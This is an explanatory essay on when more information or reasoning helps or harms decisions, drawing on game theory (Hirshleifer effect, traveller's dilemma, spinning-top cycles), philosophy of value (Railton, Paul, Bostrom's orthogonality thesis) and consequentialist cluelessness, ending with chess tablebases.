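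These figures are rough. Some come from rating lists, one from posts on a mailing list about computer Go, and some from the backgammon champion Bill Robertie. According to *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023), Robertie counted a step as a win rate of 70 to 75%, not 60%. The threshold seems to vary elsewhere too. For Go on a small 9×9 board, Cauwet and colleagues derive a depth of 14 from a range of about 2,200 rating points, but at 70 points a step that range fits more than 30 levels. They present the figures as lower bounds, which can still be true, but the gap between Go and the other games may be smaller than it looks.

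Depth also doesn't measure skill as such. Cauwet and colleagues note that a contest over who was born first would be extremely deep, since the older person always wins. They also show that Go has an absurdly large depth if every imaginable player counts. A long line of terrible players could each begin by spelling out a different number with their stones, and in any game between two of them, the one with the higher number would then resign.

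Choices can still matter a lot in poker despite its low figure. Luck decides many single games, so even large differences in skill produce win rates near one half. Suppose a player wins 55% of single games against an opponent, a lead of only half a level. If the two play 101 games and count only who won more, she will win the match about 84% of the time, a lead of four levels. Her choices are no better, but the longer contest makes their quality easier to see in the result. Any single figure for a game also averages over its positions, some of which leave much more room for error than others.

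Cauwet and colleagues also measured how much extra thinking improves play when knowledge stays the same. They used a program for Chinese Dark Chess, a variant of Chinese chess in which the pieces start face down. The program chooses a move by simulating many continuations. Against a fixed opponent on the usual board, it scored 0.49 with 300 simulations, 0.68 with 1,000, and 0.79 with 5,000, but only 0.82 with 25,000. On a board twice the size, which left more room for improvement, going from 5,000 to 25,000 simulations raised the score by 0.09.

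Jerdee and Newman measure depth by counting the levels between a typical pair of players, where one level is a lead big enough to win 73% of the time. They object to measuring from the best player to the worst because that range depends on the sample and tends to grow as more people join it. In a sample of online chess games, they found 1.17 levels between typical players, compared with 0.68 in tournament Scrabble. With those gaps, the stronger player would win about three chess games in four (excluding draws, which they removed from the data) and two Scrabble games in three.

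This measure still depends on who competes, though not on the size of the sample. A tournament for grandmasters contains few levels even though chess as a whole has many. Jerdee and Newman also tried to separate luck from skill by assuming that pure chance decides some share of the games. They estimated this share at 7% for chess, which has no random element, and 9% for Scrabble, in which players draw letters from a bag. Neither figure is strong evidence of luck, because frequent upsets can mean either that chance matters or that the opponents are well matched, and it is hard to tell which from the results alone. The same difficulty arises outside games. If a firm finds that its cleverest employees make no better decisions than the others, the work may leave little room for ability, or the firm may have hired people of similar ability.

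### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo ratings assume that players can be ranked in a single order of strength. Suppose Ana beats Ben in 70% of their games, Ben beats Cleo in 70% of theirs, and Cleo beats Ana in 70% of theirs. If they play each other equally often, all three win half of their games and end up with the same rating. The ratings then wrongly predict an even contest for every pair, and which of the three is the best player depends on the opponent.

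Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that in the games people enjoy, such cycles follow a pattern shaped like a spinning top. Height on the top represents general strength, and width represents the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in circles. The top is widest a little way up, among mediocre strategies with many different weaknesses, and narrows towards the best strategies and the worst, which are strategies for losing on purpose.

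They proved that enormous cycles exist, but not that cycles become rarer near the top. The proof uses strategies that no human would play. As with the line of terrible Go players, each strategy uses its opening moves to signal an identity number, then wins or loses on purpose depending on which opponent it has met. A designer can therefore arrange the wins and losses in any pattern, including a cycle. In Go, each player can convey at least 1,000 bits while the result is still open, which allows 2^1000 identities and a cycle at least that long. Even noughts and crosses allows every possible pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies.

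Czarnecki and colleagues based their account of the overall shape on measurements in nine games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses and the computer game StarCraft II. For most games they created about 1,000 artificial players by varying the amount of search and the random choices in standard search programs, and they added some players that tried to lose. They then had all the players play one another. To find the top group, they computed the mixture of strategies that no other strategy could beat on average. They removed its members and repeated the calculation on the rest until no players were left. A large group means that many strategies are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. The groups were largest among players of middling strength and smaller among the weakest and strongest, although the strongest players of Go on a 3×3 board still needed some variety.

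The pattern doesn't hold in every game. In Blotto, where two generals secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the groups kept growing with strength, because a good general has to be unpredictable. The samples also came from a few types of program, and Czarnecki and colleagues do not claim that the samples covered the possible strategies evenly.

Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in over one billion human chess games from two websites. They grouped the players into narrow rating bands and treated each band as one strategy. Then they counted cycles of three bands, in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. These cycles were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and rarer above and below that range, as the spinning top model predicts.

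But each band of ratings mixes attackers with defenders, so the method could miss cycles among individuals. It could also find cycles that came from chance results between evenly matched bands. When two bands had not met, Sanjaya and colleagues used the result predicted by the Elo formula, which never produces a cycle. Such gaps are likely to be most common at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players, so the procedure may account for part of the narrowing. Sanjaya and colleagues also suggest that cycles help to explain why many players get stuck between 1300 and 1700, since those players need answers to many different styles. But the only evidence is that the two peaks coincide, and Lichess, the larger of the two websites, starts new players at 1500, which may also explain why so many players are in that range.

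If the spinning top model is roughly right, calling one strong player better than another is usually safe. Among average players it can be misleading, because a move that exploits one opponent's weakness may lose to an opponent without it.

### Knowledge that prevents a bargain

Opponents also matter when they can react to what someone knows. Suppose two neighbours each own 100 coins, and one of them is about to lose everything, with each equally likely to be the one. Each values an amount of money at its square root, so the first coin is worth more than the hundredth. Without an agreement, each has an expected value of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. If they agree to share whatever is left, each will have 50 coins for certain, which are worth √50 ≈ 7.07.

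Now suppose that someone announces the loser's name before the neighbours have agreed to share. The lucky one will refuse, so one gets a utility of 10 and the other gets 0. Before the announcement, each can expect only 5. The information is free and true, and both neighbours respond to it sensibly, but it wipes out the gain from sharing. Each would give up to 25 of the guaranteed 50 to stop the announcement, since √25 = 5. If they sign a binding agreement first, the announcement does no harm.

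Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect (Hirshleifer, 1971, *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*), though Jacques Drèze had noticed earlier that information could have a negative value. It can also occur in markets with more than two people. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) showed that better information makes everyone worse off in competitive markets for sharing risk if the economy's demand is the same as that of one imaginary person who owns all its wealth. That person would be indifferent to the information, so an economist who judged everyone's welfare by that person's would miss the harm.

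Early warning also has benefits that the neighbours' case leaves out. Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021) point out in *The Two Faces of Information* that public information helps people protect themselves but makes it harder for them to insure one another. Suppose the announcement comes early enough for the unlucky neighbour to save part of his property. If he can save more than about 17 of his 100, the expected value without sharing is above 7.07, and both neighbours should welcome the announcement.

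It also matters whether the information is public. Suppose one neighbour secretly learns who will lose. She agrees to share if she will lose and refuses if he will, so she expects ½ × 7.07 + ½ × 10 = 8.54, while he expects only 3.54. But if he knows that she has found out, he will take her willingness to share as a sign that he is safe and refuse, so both will expect 5 again.

### Why information is safe in a zero-sum game

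In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Extra information cannot hurt a player in such a game, even if her opponent knows that she has it. Suppose a man hides a $10 note in one of two boxes, and a woman opens one box and keeps what she finds. She can guarantee an average of $5 by tossing a coin to choose a box, wherever he puts the note. Now suppose she has a dog that can often smell money, and the man knows this. He may find a way to confuse the dog, but he cannot push her average below $5, because she can still ignore the dog and toss the coin.

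In any game, a player can keep a guarantee of this kind by ignoring information. Zero-sum games are special because good players get no more than they can guarantee. John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee is also the lowest to which the other can hold her. In equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone, she gets exactly that amount. Since information cannot lower the guarantee, it cannot lower her equilibrium payoff.

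*Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) extended this result to a large class of games with infinitely many possible observations and actions. It built on a theorem by Marcin Pęski, the counterpart for zero-sum games of Blackwell's theorem about a single decision-maker. By Pęski's theorem, one arrangement of who knows what is at least as good for a player as another, in every such game, exactly when the two can be made identical by adding noise to her own information in the first and to her opponent's in the second. So she is never worse off when she knows more or her opponent knows less.

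Outside zero-sum games, people often get more than they could guarantee, because others have reasons to cooperate with them. The two neighbours can each guarantee only 5, and each needs the other's consent to get the extra 2.07. Information can remove this extra amount without changing the guaranteed amount.

### When others know that someone is informed

Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, takes an example from the economist Martin Osborne in which information harms the only person who receives it. Osborne's game is abstract, but its numbers fit a manager who needs an investor's money. The manager can carry out a fair plan or try one of two dishonest schemes. Exactly one of the schemes will work, each with probability one half. The manager and the investor choose at the same time, and their payoffs, with one convenient setting of Osborne's numbers, are these:

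| The manager chooses | Investor puts money in | Investor keeps her money |
|---|---|---|
| The fair plan | Manager 2, investor 2 | Manager 0.4, investor 1 |
| The scheme that works | Manager 3, investor 0 | Manager 0.6, investor 1 |
| The scheme that fails | Manager 0, investor 0 | Manager 0, investor 1 |

If the manager does not know which scheme works, trying one gives him an average of 1.5 with the investor's money and 0.3 without it. The fair plan is better for him either way. The investor can work this out, so she puts her money in and both get 2. If the manager does know which scheme works, that scheme is better for him than the fair plan, with or without her money. An investor who is aware that he knows will keep her money, and he will get 0.6.

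The knowledge raised the amount that the manager could guarantee from 0.4 to 0.6, but it lost him the investor's trust, which was worth much more. If he had learnt the answer without her suspecting, she would have invested and he would have made 3. He would like to promise to ignore what he has learnt. The agent in the previous section gained from information by keeping to a plan that no longer looked best, but the manager also needs the investor to be sure that he will keep to his.

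Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that examples like this one do not show that information harms the person who gets it, because they compare the equilibria of two separate games, one in which everybody knows the manager is ignorant and one in which everybody knows he is informed. He thinks a proper comparison includes both possibilities in one larger game. He proves that if one player's information improves while everyone else's stays the same, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

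For example, suppose the manager is informed with probability q and the investor cannot tell whether he is. Investing earns her 2 if he is ignorant and nothing if he is informed, an average of 2(1 − q), so she invests if q is below one half. An informed manager then makes 3 and an ignorant one makes 2. If q is above one half, she keeps her money, and an informed manager makes 0.6 and an ignorant one 0.4. The informed manager does better in both cases, as Neyman's theorem implies. But an honest manager who knows nothing loses the investment if she thinks he is probably informed, so he would pay to prove his ignorance.

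Neyman and Osborne agree about what happens in these cases but differ over whether a change in what the investor knows about the manager should count as part of the manager's new information. Someone who reads a document in front of witnesses changes both what they know and what the witnesses know about them. The same applies to seeing a rival's move. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that in games where moving first is an advantage, seeing the first move hurts the player who moves second. A driver who sees that the oncoming car has no steering wheel has to get out of its way. Throwing away the wheel would gain the other driver nothing if he knew that nobody could see it was gone.

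Used cars are the best-known case in economics. Suppose that half the cars on a lot are good, worth $8,000 to the dealer and $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad, worth $2,000 and $4,000. If neither side can tell which is which, a buyer will pay up to $7,000 for a random car and the dealer will accept anything above $5,000, so every car can be sold. If only the dealer can tell, he won't sell a good car for $7,000. Buyers realise this and offer no more than $4,000, so the good cars go unsold. The economist George Akerlof described this failure in 1970. Wheeler notes that the good cars would sell again if dealers knew as little as their customers, or if customers knew as much as dealers. Giving both sides the knowledge would not have helped the two neighbours, because that was what destroyed their bargain.

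A card game by Bassan and colleagues, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe, shows how people can end up worse off when each wants to know more. One player guesses aloud whether a hidden card is red or black, and then the other guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player always names the other colour and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. But the second player gains if only she looks, which raises her average to $4 and lowers the first player's to $1. He then does better to look as well, which leaves them both with $2.

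Bassan and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, identified a class of games in which everybody gains from more information. With the better information, the game must have an outcome that is at least as good for every player as any other. That outcome is then an equilibrium, and nobody can do better in any equilibrium with less information. A rescue team whose members all want only to find a lost climber would meet this condition. Bassan and colleagues also proved that if no combination of the possible payoffs is best for every player, there is some game with those payoffs in which better information leaves at least one player worse off. Players with completely opposed interests and players with fully shared interests are thus safe from harmful knowledge in different ways, but most human dealings lie between the two.

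### The traveller's dilemma

More reasoning can do similar harm even when nobody learns new facts. In 1994 the economist Kaushik Basu published a puzzle about two travellers whose airline has lost their identical antiques. The manager asks each to write down a claim between $2 and $100 without consulting the other. If the claims are equal, he pays both travellers that amount. If they differ, he treats the lower claim as the true value and pays each traveller that amount, plus $2 for the one who claimed less and minus $2 for the one who claimed more.

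Two trusting travellers might both claim $100 and get it. But one of them may notice that she would get $101 by claiming $99 while the other claims $100. If she expects the other to think of this too and claim $99, she does better to claim $98, which earns her $100 instead of $99. The same reasoning leads to lower and lower claims, one dollar at a time, until it reaches $2. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $2, which pays each of them $2.

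Up to a point, the traveller who reasons further gains. One who takes a single step while the other takes none gets $101, and the other gets $97. They lose heavily only when both follow the argument to the end, and each has reason to do that only if she is almost certain that the other will. Suppose she thinks the other traveller will claim either $100 or $2. Claiming $99 earns her $101 in the first case and nothing in the second, while claiming $2 earns her $4 or $2. The high claim is better on average if the probability of $100 exceeds about 2%. So a clever traveller who doubts that the other will follow the argument to the end should claim a high amount.

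Experiments support this explanation. In one that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported in 2001, claims had to lie between 180 and 300 cents. When the reward and penalty were 180 cents, about 80% of the players made the lowest claim, as the theory predicts. When they were only 5 cents, about 80% claimed close to the maximum, although the equilibrium is the same. The calculation from the last paragraph suggests why. For 299 to be a better claim than 180, the chance that the other player will claim 300 needs to be only 4% with a reward of 5 cents, but 60% with a reward of 180 cents.

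People who know game theory also tend to choose high numbers. Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to play Basu's original version against one another, and published the results in 2005. Of the 45 who submitted a single number, 3 chose 2, while 10 chose 100 and 23 chose from 95 to 99. Grading these experts by how closely they followed the equilibrium would give full marks to the three who chose 2, even though they could not earn more than 4 in any game.

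## Philosophical arguments: unknown values and unknowable consequences

The travellers in Basu's puzzle wanted money, and an experimenter can count how much each of them got. Nobody can measure the outcome that way for a couple deciding whether to have a child, or for a donor who pays for mosquito nets and will never learn everything that the surviving children and their descendants do. Philosophers have looked for a standard for judging such choices. Some ask what the chooser would want if she knew enough. Others judge a choice by its consequences, though nearly all of them are unknown.

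### What a fully informed self would want

In a book of 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed to test desires by exposing them to facts. A desire is rational, on his account, if it would survive repeated and vivid reminders of all the relevant information. In 1986 Peter Railton developed a related account, which defines what is good for a person in roughly these steps:

1. Take the person as she is, with her present desires and circumstances.
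2. Imagine that she gains full knowledge of those circumstances and of what each option would be like for her, and that she reasons without error.
3. Ask what this informed version of her would want the actual, uninformed person to seek.
4. Whatever that is, is good for the actual person.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie has an upset stomach and craves milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are the better choice even though he has no desire for them. Railton considers what the informed person would want for her actual self, rather than for her informed self, because the two have different needs. The informed person has no use for a map, for example, but she would want her lost and ignorant self to buy one.

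If the account is right, the true value function exists even where nobody can compute it. But the account makes full information good for choices by definition, much as Legg and Hutter's definition makes intelligence good for choices. It also doesn't imply that a little more information helps. In Pettigrew's example, a man learns that it isn't raining and walks out into the wind. He knows more than he did before, but his choice is further from what a fully informed self would advise.

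David Velleman objected in 1988 that facts have no neutral form. Statistics about a disease, a photograph of a patient and a novel about one can all be accurate and still arouse different desires, and requiring a vivid presentation doesn't settle which of them to use. A defender of the view can count only the preferences that survive every accurate presentation. This test gives an answer for Lonnie, but it may give none for someone torn between two careers.

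In 1994, David Sobel doubted that one mind could hold all the information. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self has to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Someone who remembers life in a modern city can't experience an Amish upbringing the way a person who has known nothing else does. She could live the lives one after another, forgetting each before the next begins, but she would have to remember them all at the end to compare them, and each memory may then affect how she sees the others. The usual reply is that people can learn enough about a life without living it. That is true for many comparisons, but an informed self who learns about lives this way lacks the inside knowledge that made its verdict seem authoritative.

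Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that someone who had absorbed so much would be a different person, with different traits and concerns, and that it is unclear why her wishes should count for the original one. Railton's third step partly answers this, because the informed self gives advice for the actual person's situation. People also take good advice from those who are quite unlike them. But they assume that the adviser cares about them, and an informed self might feel pity or contempt for her ordinary self. A defender could stipulate that the informed self wants what is good for the actual person, but that would make the account circular, because it was supposed to define what is good for that person.

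These objections matter little in a case like Lonnie's, where the choice is between drinks and the aim is to feel better. They are most serious for choices between whole ways of life.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Her friends who have done it say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that no human can understand it. She can't know what it would be like for her without becoming one, and the change would also alter what she cares about. Paul argues that some real decisions, such as whether to have a first child, have the same two features. Calculating expected utility requires assigning a value to each outcome, and on Paul's account a person facing such a choice can't do this.

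One reply is that people can consult surveys of thousands of parents. Paul answers that someone who decides purely on the average survey result is no longer deciding by her own sense of what her life would be like. That is a drawback, but it doesn't show that the averages are poor evidence. Pettigrew replies that a person can treat her future values as one more uncertain fact. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would value parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance that she would value it at 2, parenthood has an expected value of 6.8, which she can compare with the value of staying childless.

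This calculation works better when she doesn't know her values than when the choice would change them. If parenthood would turn a woman who loves solitude into one who hates it, someone has to decide which self's values the calculation should use. Pettigrew has proposed a weighted average over a person's past, present and future selves, but this doesn't settle how much weight each self should get. Paul suggests asking whether one wants to discover what the new life is like.

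Later satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of whether such a choice was good. The woman might be glad of her decision whether or not she has a child, and either way the decision would have helped form the person judging it.

### Whether intelligence brings better aims

Full-information accounts start from what a person already wants. A more ambitious claim is that a powerful enough reasoner would come to want better things whatever it wanted at the start. An argument David Hume made in the 1730s counts against this claim. He held that reason concerns truth and falsehood, and that desires are neither true nor false. A person's desire for milk can be mistaken if it rests on a false belief that milk will settle his stomach. But if he wants something for its own sake, no fact contradicts that desire. Hume said it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched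 finger.

Nick Bostrom drew a similar conclusion about artificial agents in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He says "more or less" because some minds may be too simple to hold a complicated goal. By intelligence he means something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A critic who thinks intelligence includes good judgement about ends would reject that definition. The thesis is only about what is possible, so clever people could still have kinder aims on average.

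On the other side, Derek Parfit described a man who cares about pain as everyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He makes no factual error and knows that Tuesday's pain will hurt just as much. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational. If he was right, reason can criticise a desire that doesn't rest on a false belief. A follower of Hume can answer that the man is very strange but not irrational, or that he acts against desires he will certainly have when Tuesday comes.

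Even if Parfit is right, concluding that intelligence improves aims requires three more assumptions. First, there must be truths about what is worth wanting. Second, general reasoning ability must help an agent find them, as it helps with mathematics, rather than lead an agent with bad moral premises to more elaborate errors. Third, an agent that recognises what is worth wanting must come to want it, yet a man can believe that cheating on his taxes is wrong and feel no urge to stop.

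Hume has to assume that there are no truths about what we should desire, whereas Bostrom can accept that such truths exist and that a clever agent would discover them, as long as some agent could know them and remain unmoved. To refute him, one would have to prove that an agent cannot know these truths and remain unmoved, which is much harder than showing that reflection often improves people's aims. Even that weaker claim is hard to test, because anyone judging whether aims have improved must rely on some view of what is worth wanting, and people with other aims may reject that view.

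### Pausing to refine one's values

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) offers a counterpart to Good's theorem for an agent who is unsure of her own values. The paper begins with an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they see only two options, dividing the fruit or fighting over it, and believe any gain for one is a loss for the other. After they think and talk, they notice that "divide the orange" covers several arrangements. The arborist mainly wants the seeds, to grow more trees, and the baker wants the rind for pastries. If each takes the part they care about, both do better than under a vague agreement to divide the orange.

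In the model, *refining* an option means splitting it into finer options that the agent had not told apart. Suppose she splits option A in two. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values she will give the two versions after reflection, and let q be the probability that doing A would have meant doing the first. The *refinement reflection principle* requires her present value for A to equal the value she expects to give it later:

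U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

She must also think the two versions might differ in value. Then, by the theorem, if A is her best option now, refining it first has a higher expected utility than choosing now. The proof is that the larger of two different numbers exceeds any average that gives weight to both, so the expected value of the better version exceeds U₀(A).

Suppose the woman with a job offer in another city could accept it and either move there, worth 4 to her, or commute, worth 8. If she hasn't thought about which she would do and is equally likely to do either, accepting is worth 6. Once she tells the two apart, she can choose to commute and gains 2. But if she would have ended up commuting nine times out of ten anyway, accepting was already worth 7.6, and reflection adds only 0.4. If her employer decides where she lives, reflection adds nothing. Much of the gain comes from controlling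 something previously left to chance. Her values need not change, and neither did those of the arborist, who wanted seeds from the start.

London and Mohseni accept this limit. They describe refinement as specifying more precisely the commitments an agent already has, and set aside the experiences Paul discusses. They also account for the time and effort that reflection takes. They assume each round of reflection brings a smaller expected gain than the last, so an agent who looks only one round ahead can't stop too early.

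The reflection principle plays the same role as Skyrms's assumption, in his theorem about free deliberation, that a person trusts his own thinking. Consider a man who has promised to help a friend move house. He suspects that if he thinks it over he will find excuses, and that the value he places on keeping the promise will fall from 8 to 5. The principle requires him to value it at 5 already. He could reasonably reply that the later value would be mistaken and that he had better not think it over. The theorem doesn't apply to him, because he doesn't trust his own thinking.

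The gain is also measured by the agent's own later valuation. A poisoner who had planned only to "poison the duke" may, on reflection, distinguish a quick poison from a slow one that nobody can trace. He now has a better option by his own values, and the theorem applies to him just as it does to the baker. To conclude that reflection leads to choices that really are better, one must also assume that people's values are closer to the truth after reflection than before. Hume and Parfit disagree about this, and the mathematics does not settle it.

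London and Mohseni extend the result in two directions. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may discover an option that is better on both counts, and then doesn't need to weigh one against the other. The theorem on this point adds little to its premise, since it assumes that the person gives such a discovery some chance and concludes that the discovery has some chance.

They also argue that refinement helps in dealings between people, where extra information can do harm. In a zero-sum game, if one player refines an option, the expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero. They exclude chess and poker, because the rules of those games keep the players' interests opposed. Their theorem, as stated, rules out only surprises that are perfectly opposed for the two players, but the proof assumes that the surprises are not negatively correlated at all.

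For bargains like the one over the orange, they use John Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. When each side cares only about the part the other doesn't want, both payoffs double. The general proof relies on the false claim that adding possible deals never lowers either side's payoff under Nash's rule. Suppose the best deal gives each side 0.75, and a new one gives 1 to the first side and 0.7 to the second. The rule picks the new deal because the product rises from 0.56 to 0.70, but the second side gets less. When the two sides start from symmetrical positions, each can still expect to gain on average, since a higher product of gains also means a higher total. But a particular baker may end up with less than she would have without the conversation.

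### Consequences that nobody can foresee

People may know what they value and still be unable to tell which act brings more of it. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this to argue against *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller quotes the story Lenman's argument rests on. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard destroys a village but spares one pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy eventually leads to Hitler's crimes.

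Lenman holds that such cases are the norm. Any act that changes who is born also changes who is born in later generations, and the differences multiply over time. Even small acts can do this, because a delay of a few seconds can change which sperm fertilises an egg. Foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny fraction of the total, and nobody can tell whether an act was right by consequentialist standards. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* apply this argument to Hitler. His starting the Holocaust also changed who was later born, so a consequentialist would have to say that it is almost impossible to know whether he acted wrongly. The argument concludes that consequentialism must be false, because we plainly can know this.

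Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that unknowable consequences are a problem for every plausible moral theory, not only consequentialism, because all of them give consequences some weight. One of the two ways she considers to avoid the problem is G. E. Moore's suggestion that the effects of an act fade with time, like ripples on a pond. But if helping an old woman across a road changes which child someone conceives that night, everything that child does is an effect of the help, and most lives contain things that matter more than one road crossing.

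The other hope, that unforeseen effects cancel out, is only partly right. Greaves notes that the net effect of many independent steps tends to grow in proportion to the square root of their number. If an act had a million later effects, each as likely to add one unit of value as to remove one, their total would typically be about 800 units, positive or negative. An act with one foreseeable unit of benefit would then have about a 50.04% chance of actually being the better act.

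Shiller defends a version of Moore's idea. If many events are a matter of genuine chance, an act leaves open a vast number of possible futures, and the futures that could follow one act will resemble those that could follow another, much as two large random samples resemble each other. Similarly, placing the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the chance of drawing it after a fair shuffle. Hitler might never have been born without Richard's mercy, but that mercy may hardly have changed the chance that someone like him would come to power. This reply fails if the laws of nature fix everything in advance, which is an unsettled question in physics.

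Greaves relies instead on expected value, the evidence-relative sense of "best". For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two possibilities should have equal probability, so they cancel out, and the difference in expected value comes only from the foreseeable benefit. In the example with a million later effects, helping has an expected advantage of exactly one unit.

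Lenman objects that this relies on a *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another. The unrestricted principle contradicts itself. If someone will draw a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the probability of red is one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when they are red and nine other colours. Greaves replies that some restricted form must be right, although nobody has formulated it yet, because people rely on such reasoning when they consider coins of unknown bias and interpret medical trials. Each story about the old woman has an exact counterpart, and it would be very odd to consider one more likely than the other.

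*Consequentialism and cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers his charge that one life is a drop in the ocean by arguing that a life is worth just as much when larger, unknown stakes exist alongside it. Lenman also calls it sophistry to treat total ignorance of an act's massive consequences like knowledge that it has none. The reply accepts that the two differ, but says the difference lies in people's attitudes. If opening a magic box will either cause a future genocide or prevent one, and the owner has no clue which, she has no reason to open it or to leave it shut, but she should be desperate to find out more.

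### When the reasons point in different directions

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's *simple* cluelessness and thinks they pose no real problem. In *complex* cluelessness, someone has some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be much better than those of another, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children. But saving children also changes the size of later populations, and outside funding might weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so no principle of indifference can balance them.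 *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

Suppose that nets bring a direct benefit of 1, and that their effect on population is worth either +3 or −3. If p is the probability that the population effect is good, donating has an expected value of 1 + 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 2, compared with 0 for not donating. Donating is better if p is above one third. A donor who can't justify choosing one value of p between 0.2 and 0.8 over another is left with expected values from −0.8 to 2.8. This differs from a tie, in which any improvement to one option would make it the better choice. Here, even if the nets became 50% more effective, the expected values would still range from −0.3 to 3.3.

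The most direct response is for the donor to choose using a best estimate of p. Greaves allows that this may be correct. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, contrasts her caution with the view of the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who calls the response naive because no single number can reasonably sum up so much uncertainty. Two equally careful donors could settle on estimates of 0.3 and 0.4 and make opposite choices, and nobody could show that either was wrong.

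If the donor keeps the whole range of probabilities, as with Ellsberg's urn, she needs another rule. A permissive rule allows any option unless another is better on every probability in the range, so it allows both donating and not donating. Greaves finds this unsatisfying because it puts the donor in the same position as someone choosing between two equally good options, who has nothing to agonise over. A strict rule, which allows an option only if no other is better on any probability in the range, would forbid both. Greaves thinks a more promising view is that there is no determinate answer about which option is permissible, which at least explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) uses the permissive rule and concludes that no compelling decision theory that takes long-run effects and deep uncertainty seriously also supports the usual priorities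 of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources.

Two further proposals are meant to preserve ordinary verdicts. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if no one can trace the effects of a single act. This helps if the record of a pattern includes the disputed effects, but no record yet covers centuries. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, develop the common-sense idea that people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about. The donor can then count the children the nets protect and leave out the distant people she can say nothing about. But this method can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. One of its two versions can also conflict with the principle that an option with better results in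 every possible state is better. Kollin and colleagues respond to the problem of circular rankings with a rule for sequences of choices that stops anyone from exploiting such rankings.

More knowledge can cause this problem. A donor who knows only that bed nets save children may be sure her donation does good, then become unsure when she reads about its possible effects on fertility and politics. Her choice need not be any worse, but neither she nor anyone judging it can still rank it against the alternatives. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, continues to defend a sweeping version of this worry and asks for critiques. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* summarises his position as the claim that evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions better serve the impartial good, and reports that nobody has yet published a definitive answer.

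Greaves herself points out that the same structure appears when a government decides whether to go to war, or when someone chooses a degree course or considers giving up caffeine. Most people facing such decisions use their judgement and aren't much troubled that it is partly arbitrary. She suggests that either donors worry too much or her three conditions miss what troubles them. People who judge everyday choices avoid this difficulty by limiting which people and effects they count. Jill's choice of drug A was better for her patient, but that judgement leaves out any effects on the patient's great-grandchildren.

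## Records of games where moves can be checked

A chess move starts a long chain of events, but the rules limit which of them count. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and nothing that happens afterwards changes the score. For some chess positions, computers have worked out the exact result of every legal move if both sides then play perfectly. These solved positions are about the closest researchers have to a true value function.

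### Chess endings with a known answer

In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan wanted to study decisions that are hard even for experts, that people have made millions of times, and for which a computer can find the right answer. Laboratory studies of chess had known answers but covered few decisions. Chess engines, programs that play chess and estimate the value of each move, can grade millions of moves and easily beat the best humans. But an engine's highest-rated move may not be the best one. The engine may also rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, and counting the lower-rated move as an error would mix the engine's mistakes with the player's.

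Anderson and colleagues therefore used a *tablebase*, a table that gives the result under best play for every position with few pieces. Programmers build one by working backwards from finished games, such as checkmates. They mark every position from which a player can win in one move, then every position in which all moves let the opponent win, and continue until each position has a result. The table in this study covered positions with up to six pieces, including the kings. Seven-piece tables existed but needed more than a hundred terabytes of storage.

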